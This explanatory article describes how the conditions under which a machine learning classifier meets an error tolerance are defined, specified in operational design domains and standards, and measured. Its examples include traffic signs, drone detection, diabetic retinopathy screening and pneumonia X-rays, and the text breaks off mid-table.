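# The reliability domain of a machine learning model: fixing it in design and measuring it in evaluation

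## What does it mean to say where a classifier can be trusted?

The reliability domain of a machine learning model is the set of conditions under which its error rate stays within a stated tolerance. A condition is any describable property of an input or its setting, such as rain, the type of camera or a patient's age. People need the idea because a single accuracy figure summarises one collection of examples, and a model with a good figure can still be wrong about a large share of cases of a particular kind.

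A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories: an email to "spam" or "not spam", a photograph of a road sign to "stop" or "give way". Nobody writes its rules by hand. Developers collect examples with correct labels, the training set, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. They then count its mistakes on other labelled examples, the test set. The share of mistakes is the error rate. (A regression model predicts a number instead of a category, and for it the size of the typical deviation does the same job.)

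Grote, Genin and Sullivan set out the theory behind this practice in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The theory treats examples as random draws from a probability distribution and defines accuracy as the probability that the classifier labels a new draw correctly. Developers who choose a model and test it on the same examples tend to overestimate its accuracy, so they need test examples that played no part in the choice. The success rate on those examples is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future cases, provided the future cases come from the same distribution, which they often do not. Any difference between the distribution behind the data and the distribution of cases the model is used on is called distribution shift.

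### Two definitions

Write f for the classifier, X for an input, Y for the correct label and ε for the tolerance, the highest error rate that the use allows. A domain D is reliable on average if

P(f(X) ≠ Y | X in D) ≤ ε.

The probability here comes from the random draw of the input. As *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) points out, a fixed model gives the same input the same correct or incorrect answer every time. An error rate of 3% in D means that 3% of the inputs in D, weighted by how often they occur, get a wrong label.

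The stricter definition starts from a list of conditions C₁, C₂ and so on that together make up D. D is reliable condition by condition if

P(f(X) ≠ Y | X in Cᵢ) ≤ ε for every condition Cᵢ on the list.

Take a traffic-sign classifier, with invented figures.

| Condition | Error rate | Share of test set | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1% | 80% | 65% |
| Daytime rain | 4% | 15% | 15% |
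| Night rain | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **2.9%** | **7.25%** |

The overall error rate on the test set is 0.80 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.9%, which is within a tolerance of 3%. When each condition is assessed separately, only clear days meet that tolerance. Night rain makes up 5% of the test images and accounts for just over half of the errors, but the average stays below 3% because 80% of the images show clear days.

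Now suppose the vehicles drive mostly in a wet northern winter, where the three conditions occur in the shares shown in the last column. The average error rate becomes 0.65 × 1% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.25%, although the model and its error rate in each condition have not changed. The model also passed the original test only narrowly. With daytime rain held at 15% of the images, the average exceeds 3% once night rain makes up more than about 5.3%.

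Two testers can both count correctly and still measure different accuracies for the same classifier if they test it on different mixes of cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, sold with a promise of 90% accuracy in Germany. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Both would get 90.7% if they weighted their results by Germany's actual ratio of roughly three dogs to four cats. Wiesbrock concludes that test cases must match the operating profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use.

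Weighting corrects the average for one known profile. The stricter definition doesn't require knowing the profile, because any weighted average of numbers at or below ε is also at or below ε. A domain that passes condition by condition therefore passes on average under every mix of the listed conditions. But a domain can pass on average under one mix and still include a condition that fails, as night rain shows. Under the average definition, anyone can therefore include a bad condition in a "reliable" domain by diluting it with better ones. For example, clear days and night rain together, in their test-set proportions, have an error rate of 2.7%.

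The stricter definition depends on how finely its list divides the conditions. If the list has a single entry, "all weather", the definition reduces to the average. A separate entry for every possible image would require the classifier to get every image right, since a fixed classifier's error rate on one image is either 0 or 100%. The mathematics doesn't determine the right level of detail between these extremes, and engineers disagree about it in practice. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) gives the example of asphalt type, which some standards might include as a relevant attribute of a road and others might leave out as too fine. A claim that uses the stricter definition therefore has to include its list.

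Official guidance tends to favour the average. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute, says that accuracy figures should always come with test sets representative of expected use, but only that they "may include" separate results for different segments of the data. The average is what a fleet operator needs to estimate how many signs its vehicles will misread next year, but it is of little help to someone who commutes on rainy nights.

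Neither definition protects against every kind of distribution shift. In the traffic-sign example, only the mix of conditions changed, so the figures for each condition still held. But a shift can also happen within a condition. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) mentions the possibility that German stop signs get a new design. The 1% for clear days would then describe signs that are no longer in use. Grote and colleagues give a medical example, in which the virus behind COVID-19 mutated and many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value. Reweighting old test results cannot reveal such changes.

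### Intended, measured and operating domains

People who speak of "where the model works" may have any of several regions in mind. The traffic-sign classifier can keep them apart.

The intended domain is the set of conditions in which the designers say, before any test, that the model should work. Suppose they list clear days, rain by day or night, and daytime fog, all on German roads. Transport engineers record such decisions in a document called an operational design domain. The training data cover a somewhat different set of conditions, because developers work with the photographs they can get. These developers have many photographs of clear days, some of rain, a batch of snow scenes left over from an earlier project, and none of fog.

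The measured domain consists of the conditions for which tests of the finished model support a claim of reliability. With the 3% threshold applied to each condition separately, it contains only clear days. The operating domain consists of the conditions the vehicles actually meet, including clear days, both kinds of rain and, once a driver crosses the border, French signs.

Daytime rain is on the designers' list, in the training data and on the road, but the classifier misses the tolerance in it by one percentage point. The designers also want the classifier to handle fog, but neither the training set nor the test set contains any images of it. The training set does include images of snow, although nobody asked for snow or tested the classifier on it. French signs turn up in use, although nobody planned for them.

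The reliability domain itself differs from all of these, including the measured domain, because it is a fact about the model and the world, whether or not anyone has established it. If the classifier misreads only 2% of signs in fog, for example, fog would belong to its reliability domain even before anyone had run the test needed to justify saying so.

Published projects show the same gaps. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a model that estimates a helicopter's weight from a short run of flight measurements. The engineers start with the ranges that the aircraft's systems can supply, and may narrow the domain where the datasets have too little coverage or where the model behaves poorly. A region can have either problem without the other.

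Coverage is a property of the dataset, but how much sparse coverage increases a model's errors depends on the model. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) compares a hybrid model with a random forest at predicting how far a thin shell's real buckling load falls below the theoretical one. It also measures how isolated each sample is from its nearest neighbour in the data. The hybrid model's errors lay mostly within about 0.08 of zero, and so did its errors on most of the samples from the sparsest regions. The random forest more often overestimated the shell's strength, although the data were equally sparse for both models.

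The gap between the intended and the operating domain has a price that engineers can calculate. Kläs and colleagues consider a stop-sign recogniser for public streets in Germany, with a target of at most 0.002 for the probability that it misses a stop sign and gives no warning. Let p be the probability of such a failure inside the intended scope and q the probability that an input comes from outside it. There are infinitely many ways to be outside, and nobody can test them representatively, so the calculation assumes the worst, that every out-of-scope input produces a failure. The total is then at most

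p(1 − q) + q.

If q is 0.0005, or one input in 2,000, then p must fall from 0.002 to about 0.0015, so even rare trips across the border use up a quarter of the permitted failures. The worst-case assumption is pessimistic, since a German-trained recogniser would presumably read many French stop signs correctly, but no lower failure rate can be justified without tests.

### What different fields call it

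"Reliability domain" is not a settled term, and each field has its own vocabulary.

| Field | Usual term | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, materials science, some structural engineering | applicability domain, or domain of applicability | the region of inputs, usually near the training data, where specialists take predictions to be valid |
| Environmental modelling | area of applicability | the places on a map where conditions resemble the training data closely enough for the estimated error to hold |
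| Road vehicles | operational design domain (ODD) | the intended domain of the driving system |
| Aviation | operational domain for the whole system, ODD for its machine learning part | the intended domain at two levels of detail |
| Work on uncertainty wrappers | target application scope | the intended domain |

The first two rows start from the data and the others from the designers' plans. Chemists ask whether they can believe the prediction for a new compound. According to *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025), they cannot tell without an applicability domain. In 2021, Meyer and Pebesma proposed the environmental version, which has a similar purpose. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes it as the area where the model could learn the relevant relationships, so its test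 performance can be used to estimate the map's accuracy there. Both terms rest on the hypothesis that error is low close to the data, and that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

The operational design domain (ODD) began in transport as the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is meant to operate safely. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* separates an operational domain for the whole system from an ODD for the machine learning component, where data selection needs finer detail. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) gives every layer of the design its own ODD, the portion of the larger domain in which that layer should function properly. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026)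 calls the ODD concept "not well-defined" and warns that boundaries at the system level do not always match boundaries in the data.

An uncertainty wrapper is software around a model that estimates how likely the current output is to be wrong. One of its tasks is to check whether the input lies within the target application scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests checking, for example, a vehicle's GPS position.

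Two terms are easily confused with similar ones. Aviation's "operational domain" is a specification of foreseeable conditions, so it corresponds to the intended domain, not to the operating domain that a system meets in service. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) use "application domain" for the inputs that developers expect in operation and intend the system to process correctly. This is also an intended domain, unlike the chemists' "applicability domain", which starts from the data.

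### Task, tolerance and model version

NIST, adopting a definition from an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required" and "under given conditions". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, objects that this does not define what performing as required means. For a classifier, that is defined only when someone states the task, the tolerance and the model version.

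What counts as an error depends on the task. For the stop-sign recogniser of Kläs and colleagues, a missed sign without a warning is an error, but a false alarm is not. If the same recogniser's task were never to brake without cause, false alarms would be the errors, so the same images would yield a different error rate and possibly a different domain.

The boundary of the reliability domain depends on the tolerance. When each condition is judged separately, the traffic-sign classifier has no reliability domain at a tolerance of 0.5%. At 1% it is reliable on clear days, at 4% also in daytime rain, and only at 30% also in night rain. Grote and colleagues tie the acceptable loss of accuracy to the consequences of errors in the field concerned, which no test can determine. Materials scientists face the same choice. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware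 Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) concedes that there is no universal ground truth about which materials lie inside a model's domain. It sets the boundary at about 0.5 on a scaled error measure because lower values went with very good performance.

The version matters because retraining replaces f with another function. Training on extra photographs of night rain might lower the 30% error rate in those conditions and raise the 1% rate on clear days, and the old test results would not measure either change. EASA's guidance covers only models that developers freeze at approval, not those that keep learning in service.

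### Repeatability, calibration and robustness

The word "reliability" has other uses. ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms that the Bureau of Indian Standards quotes, defines it as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". Repeatability means that the same input always gets the same output, and a fixed classifier has it even for signs that it always misreads. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A classifier that reports 70% confidence in night rain and is right 70% of the time is well calibrated there, but its 30% error rate is far above a 3% tolerance. Robustness is stability of performance across a stated range of changes, so a classifier with a 10% error rate in every kind of weather is robust to weather but does not meet the 3% tolerance in any of those conditions.

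These qualities are distinct in experiments as well as in definition. In work that CSET funded, a Stanford laboratory evaluated more than 500 models on three image tasks: animal species, cancer in medical images, and land use in satellite photographs. The researchers measured accuracy on familiar and on slightly altered data, detection of unfamiliar inputs, calibration, and resistance to deliberate tampering. Almost every change to the training improved one of these measures and left the others about the same. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a loosely related task, which raised the combined score by more than 10% but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

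## How do designers fix a domain before the model is tested?

Transport engineers write the operational design domain (ODD), their record of the intended domain, before anyone measures the model's accuracy. Designers usually start from short descriptions of the system in use. They turn these into attributes with ranges, rule out combinations that cannot occur or that they do not want to support, and translate the result into properties of the model's inputs. They then use this specification to derive the training data and the tests.

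Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024), in *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, followed this route for a system that guards sensitive sites against intruding drones. Its radar scans up to 5 km and sorts what it finds into drones, birds and other objects, but it sorts small objects poorly. A camera therefore photographs the object, and a model confirms what it is. The model is an object detector, which draws a box around each object in an image and assigns it a category.

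### From scenarios to ranges

Experts in the field supplied the scenarios. One is set in Europe at 2 pm on a clear winter day. The system stands in a built-up area with buildings less than 15 metres high. A drone measuring 50 by 50 by 20 centimetres appears on the left, 450 metres away, and flies straight towards the system at 1 metre per second. The sun is visible on the left of the image.

Each scenario describes a single event, but the domain has to cover every event the system must handle, so the engineers identified the elements in each scenario and their attributes. They took their categories from ISO 34503, a standard for automated driving. Environmental conditions include the time, season and weather. Scenery is anything that stays in place, such as buildings, though the project also counts the sun. Dynamic elements are things that move, here drones and birds. The engineers then gave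 each attribute a range or list of permitted values, and published a selection of these.

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Type of intruder | quadrotor or birotor |
| Size of intruder | 0.5 to 1 m |
| Type of area | urban, suburban or countryside |
| Time of day | 6 am to 10 pm |
| Lighting | sunny to slightly cloudy |

Each row also excludes some cases. Fixed-wing drones are outside this domain, and so is any drone under a heavily overcast sky.

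Long lists of attributes become hard to handle, so designers merge some of them. Belcaid and colleagues suggest including the presence of clouds in a single lighting attribute. Merging can hide a difference that matters. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) give the example of combining the type of precipitation with its intensity. They recommend temporarily splitting merged ranges to confirm that no new safety-critical behaviour appears.

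The list should also include the state of the equipment. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai et al., 2023) sorts parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters are external to the aircraft and include weather and, for optical sensors, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters, such as altitude and speed, describe the aircraft itself. System health parameters specify whether the system must also work with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface.

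A range does not show how often each value occurs, so both groups of engineers want the domain to include distributions where they matter. Belcaid and colleagues assign the job of specifying these distributions to the experts who write the scenarios.

### Ruling out combinations

If designers only list a range for each attribute, they permit every combination of values. This is too permissive in the drone list, where the time of day runs until 10 pm and the lighting goes no darker than "slightly cloudy", although it is dark at 10 pm in a European winter. The two ranges leave it unclear whether winter evenings belong to the domain. Designers could settle this with a rule linking season, time and light.

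Such rules are familiar in aviation, where a flight envelope specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, the envelope is an irregular hexagon. They assign the take-off portion to a machine learning component, with speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. These ranges form a rectangle, and one corner, Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, represents an aircraft standing on a runway at that height. They remove that corner because no such runway exists.

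Stefani and colleagues do the same for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They separate dependencies that follow from physics from those that engineers can only estimate from data. In their scenarios each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, so the vertical gap between two aircraft shrinks by at most about 107 feet per second. In the last five seconds before they pass each other, they can close a gap of about 530 feet. An intruder 1,500 feet higher at the start of those five seconds therefore poses no danger, and engineers can exclude that combination of height and time by arithmetic alone. The whole method reduced the space to verify by roughly 60%.

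The aircraft may still meet a rare combination, so Stefani and colleagues accept excluding one for its rarity only if the certification authority agrees. They keep any combination whose relevance is uncertain.

Designers also have to decide about difficult cases one at a time. EASA's guidance asks them to identify conditions that need special attention, and either cover them in training and testing or remove them from the domain. Belcaid and colleagues want their domain to include a drone that an intruder has painted green to blend in with grass. Distant aeroplanes and helicopters can also look like drones, but they exclude these as outliers. A ban on installing the system near airports would make such outliers rarer. Part of the domain's boundary would then be a rule for the customer, which the engineers could enforce only through the instructions they supply.

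### From the system to the model

A detector that receives only pixel values has no direct access to the season or the type of area, so engineers have to restate the domain in terms of images. They do this in the separate ODD that EASA requires for the machine learning part.

The unit that receives its own ODD is the "ML constituent", meaning the model together with the processing before and after it. In the drone project, the processing before the model prepares the camera image, and the processing after it calculates where the intruder is. Belcaid and colleagues list these conditions, among others, for the constituent:

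- Objects occupy between 20 and 400 square pixels, and 95% of them occupy no more than 100.
- Objects are equally likely to appear anywhere in the image.
- The main patterns in the image repeat at intervals of more than 20 pixels, which allows for backgrounds from clear sky to grass.
- The average brightness of the image lies within a set range.

Some of the constituent's conditions are translated from the system's conditions, and others follow from technical choices. Translation makes the system's conditions measurable. For example, a condition on weather can become a condition on average brightness, which a program can compute for every photograph in a dataset. The translation cannot be exact, because very different scenes can have the same average brightness. An image may therefore meet the constituent's condition even though it shows weather outside the system's domain.

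A model's domain can be smaller than that of the constituent it belongs to. Kaakai and colleagues suppose that there are too few take-off data from below sea level to train a model. They restrict the model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, but the constituent remains responsible for altitudes down to −1,300 feet. It therefore needs another way to produce an answer for take-offs from airports below sea level, such as a conventional program. Designers may also give a model a larger domain than the system has, as a safety margin.

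Designers may also have to correct the requirements after setting a limit. A limit of Mach 0.4, for example, excludes many take-offs by heavy cargo aircraft. That is right if the designers meant to leave cargo aircraft out, but if they forgot them, a requirement is missing and the limit has to rise, in this case to Mach 0.5.

### Inputs at and beyond the boundary

Kaakai and colleagues sort inputs by where they lie relative to the boundary, because designers must plan a different response to each kind. The table shows their categories for the take-off model, whose domain runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 0 to 15,000 feet.

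| Category | Example | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | The model must answer correctly, including on inputs that it never saw in training |
| Edge case: one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | The model must answer correctly, and a monitor watches for extreme values |
| Feasible corner case: several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | As for an edge case |
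| Outlier: outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | The constituent keeps the input from the model and uses another function |
| Infeasible corner case: a corner that designers cut off | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft | As for an outlier |
| Inlier: a data error that looks normal | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft, at Mach 0.35 | The system compares the reading with an independent source |

An input's category depends on the layer. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent, whose domain extends that far down. The constituent therefore has to handle the input correctly, even though the model must never receive it. If an input is also outside the constituent's domain, the surrounding subsystem has to detect it and switch to something else.

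Inliers are hard to catch because they look normal. In the example, the model would produce a control value suited to 20,000 feet when the aircraft is at 2,000 feet, and a check of the permitted ranges would not detect the error. Such a check would also miss inputs that fit all the listed ranges only because the designers left out a condition that matters, such as air temperature.

Engineers disagree on what "edge case" means. Kaakai and colleagues define it geometrically, as a case with exactly one parameter at its limit. Belcaid and colleagues use it for unusual situations that deserve attention, such as a green drone in the grass, where every listed parameter could be in the middle of its range.

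### From the domain to data and tests

Once the conditions are stated in terms of images, engineers can check a dataset against each one. Belcaid and colleagues found that their initial images failed the condition on position, because 70% of the objects were in a narrow central area. A detector trained on such images might learn to associate drones with the middle of the picture and miss those entering from the side. The radar would normally point the camera at the object, so objects would often be central in use too, but the engineers chose not to rely on this.

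Filming more drones would have been expensive, and many pictures of one flight add little independent information, so the engineers made new images from old ones. They surrounded each photograph with background images, then cut out a 640 by 640 pixel window at a random position that still contained the drone. This changed the drone's position in the picture but not its size. They also varied the brightness and the backgrounds, joined small images into mosaics, and created pictures with zero to four drones. The final dataset was more than three times as large as the original. They then split it into training, validation and test sets, each of which has to satisfy the domain's conditions.

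Altered copies fill some gaps better than others. Moving a drone to the edge of the picture produces a realistic example of that position, but it does not add a new type of drone. The engineers split the data into training and test sets last, so unless they kept all copies of a photograph together, some could end up in each set and make the test easier than real use.

The check on object size has a simpler problem. The domain requires 95% of objects to occupy at most 100 square pixels. The engineers concluded that their data complied because almost 95% of the boxes were smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. But a box of that size covers 10,000 square pixels, 25 times the domain's upper limit of 400. The limits may have been meant as lengths, but as published, the check doesn't establish that the data comply.

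The detector must classify at least 90% of objects correctly in the two nearer distance zones and at least 80% in the farthest one. Missed drones and false alarms must each stay below 20%, and it must answer within 50 milliseconds. The requirements cover only average performance within each zone, so good results on sunny test images could hide failures on slightly cloudy days.

### Standards for cars and aircraft

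ISO 34503, published in 2023, standardises how developers of automated driving systems describe an ODD. It provides a hierarchy of attributes under three headings. Scenery includes road type, junctions, bridges, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles such as smoke or dust, lighting, and the availability of communication and positioning signals. Dynamic elements cover the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own speed. The standard also sets a format for stating which conditions the domain includes, which it excludes, and which it permits only in combination with others. For instance, a developer might allow heavy rain only below a certain speed.

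The standard leaves the values to the developer. A slow shuttle bus in a city centre and a lorry that drives itself only on motorways can have ODDs with almost nothing in common, and both can conform. A regulator or customer can use the shared vocabulary to compare the two documents entry by entry. The standard sets no threshold for how well a vehicle must drive in the conditions its developer includes.

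Aviation has no finished equivalent for machine learning. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing software standards such as DO-178 are not enough because they are designed for systems that engineers develop from written requirements, while a machine learning system gets its behaviour from data.

EASA published the current issue of its guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third issue on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), symbolic AI and highly automated operations, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August. The guidance is meant to prepare for rules but is not itself a rule. EASA describes the objectives in the 2024 issue as a first set, not as definitive or detailed means of compliance. Binding requirements are to come from a separate proposal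 of November 2025, NPA 2025-07, which was still a proposal in September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, is drafting it as ARP6983/ED-324. Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. Belcaid and colleagues expected a public version in the second quarter of 2025. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment that August, in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and the committee's slides from the same month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a companion document on use cases to follow in mid-2027. The engineers on the drone project, which has "certified"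 in its title, followed only part of a draft.

### The medical counterpart

Medical regulators have their own form of the intended domain. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a device for stated "indications for use", which name the condition, the patients and often the equipment. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first autonomous system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the blood vessels of the retina and can cause blindness. "Autonomous" means the software gives a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images.

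The indications fix the domain. The system detects "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in adults who have diabetes and have not been diagnosed with retinopathy before, and it works with one camera, the Topcon NW400. The FDA added groups that should not use it, including patients with persistent vision loss, patients who have had retinal laser treatment or surgery, and pregnant patients, in whom the disease can advance very quickly.

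Image quality is also a condition, and the software checks it. If the photographs are too poor, the operator has to take new ones, and if those are still too poor, the patient gets no result. Staff check the conditions on patients. For example, they have to ask whether a patient is pregnant, because a photograph of the retina doesn't show it.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system in the setting its developers intended. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The developers froze the software before the trial. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after a standard four-hour training session, because a trial with expert photographers would have tested an easier domain. For comparison, professional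 photographers took more extensive images of the same patients, and an independent reading centre graded those images.

The researchers set a threshold in advance of 85% for sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. They measured a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). The system returned a result for 96.1% of the patients whose reference images the reading centre could grade.

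The trial used the same camera and the same kind of patients as the indications specify, and its operators resembled the people who would use the device. The results therefore apply directly to the domain as written, though only on average. At a sensitivity of 87.2%, the system missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease. That met the target for screening people who might otherwise get no eye examination, but it would be poor for a test meant to rule the disease out for good.

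### What European law asks providers to state

The European Union's AI Act has a general version of the same idea. Article 3(12) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The intended purpose is based on what the provider states in the instructions for use, the technical documentation, and promotional and sales material, so a provider that advertises a detector for all weather cannot easily limit it to sunny conditions in the manual.

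For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act adds duties that build on that purpose. Under Article 13, the instructions must state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used, and give specifications for the input data. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

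This falls short of a complete domain as defined here. Under Article 13's wording, a provider of a traffic-sign classifier could declare 97% accuracy and add that rain at night may reduce it. The article does not clearly require the provider to publish the 30% error rate for rain at night or to say how much rain is too much, so a buyer could know that the domain has a boundary without knowing where it lies.

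The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by European safety law. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For aviation, EASA is separately writing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into its own specifications through NPA 2025-07.

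Many developers publish statements of intended use without any legal duty to. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a short document to accompany each model, with sections on its intended uses, intended users and out-of-scope uses. Their example card, for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, lists light-hearted applications such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures. Detecting emotions is out of scope because the people who labelled the training images judged only how the faces looked. The card includes no limits on how dark a photograph may be or how far a face may turn away, so a tester would still have to convert the statement into attributes with ranges.

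### What a written domain secures

Once the domain is written down, engineers can find out which tests are missing. Stefani and colleagues divide each attribute's range into intervals and count a combination of intervals as covered if at least one test falls inside it. Their program lists every permitted combination that has no test. The engineers write new scenarios from the list and repeat the process until no gaps remain. They must judge how finely to divide the ranges, because wide intervals can hide dangerous gaps and narrow ones soon produce more combinations than anyone can test. EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but does not specify how applicants should demonstrate this.

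A written domain also makes a model's makers answerable for their claim. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants early on what the limits of the intended domain are and what the system should not be used for. If the drone detector later misses a quadrotor on a sunny morning in the suburbs, its makers cannot say they never meant it to work there. Fixed-wing drones are outside the domain, so if the detector misses one, what matters is whether the makers told the customer about the restriction.

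Coverage doesn't show that the model works in the domain. A combination counts as covered even if the model gave the wrong answer in its only test. One right answer wouldn't prove much either, since another input from the same intervals might produce an error. Stefani and colleagues make this point by citing a result from software testing that running faulty code exposes the fault only if the fault disturbs the program's state and the disturbance reaches the output. They regard coverage as a precondition for correct behaviour but not a guarantee of it.

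The drone project shows that designers can specify a domain in detail without establishing how accurate the model is within it. Belcaid and colleagues published ranges for the system, conditions for its images, an account of how they corrected the data, and accuracy targets of 80% in the farthest zone and 90% in the two nearer ones. They also measured how long the detector takes to process an image. But they reported no measured detection accuracy, so their paper provides no evidence that the detector meets those targets.

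## Why is an implicit domain hard to write down?

Few classifiers come with a specification as detailed as the drone detector's. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that machine-learned components rarely have clearly specified requirements. Such a component still works in some conditions and fails in others, and its users expect it to work in certain circumstances. But its domain is implicit, so anyone writing it down must reconstruct it from the data or from those expectations.

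### Training data as the specification

A system's environment is often too complex to reduce to a clear input domain, as Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*. They suggest that one could treat the training data as the detailed requirements.

A dataset describes a boundary poorly because it consists of separate points. It gives the right answer for each photograph but doesn't show how far the scene can change before that answer stops being reliable. Gaps in the data are also ambiguous. The traffic-sign developers had photographs of snow but none of fog, so someone who reconstructed the intended domain from their files would include snow and exclude fog, the reverse of what the designers wanted.

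Measuring the dataset helps only partly. An engineer can compute the brightness of every training photograph and define the domain as the range from darkest to brightest. But this assumes that brightness matters, and the photographs have countless other properties the engineer could have measured.

### Concepts without a complete definition

A written domain for a pedestrian detector has to define "pedestrian". The word covers a person walking across the road, but it is less clear whether it covers someone on an electric scooter, a worker whose upper half sticks out of a manhole, or a toddler on a parent's shoulders (who might count as a second pedestrian or as part of the first). The answer depends on the purpose, since a car should brake for all of them, but a city counting foot traffic would leave out the scooter rider. Nobody can list every such case in advance, and people usually notice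 a gap in a definition when they meet a case it doesn't settle.

The people or programs that label the training data settle these cases one at a time, and may do so inconsistently. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, combined chest X-rays from several hospital systems. For one of them, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a program used radiologists' reports to label the X-rays, marking one positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Labels from the other sources were stricter. A model trained on the combined data would therefore learn some mixture of two meanings of "pneumonia". An X-ray alone also cannot establish pneumonia in the medical sense, because doctors diagnose it only when the patient has matching symptoms.

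### Conditions that people do not notice

Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals that supplied no training data. They used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

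A model trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It also scored lower on each training hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays carried the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. In a random pair of one positive and one negative X-ray from the combined set, the positive one comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH about three times in four. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

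The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right, but the network did not need it. The researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

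To test whether pneumonia models use this, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals differed from group to group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
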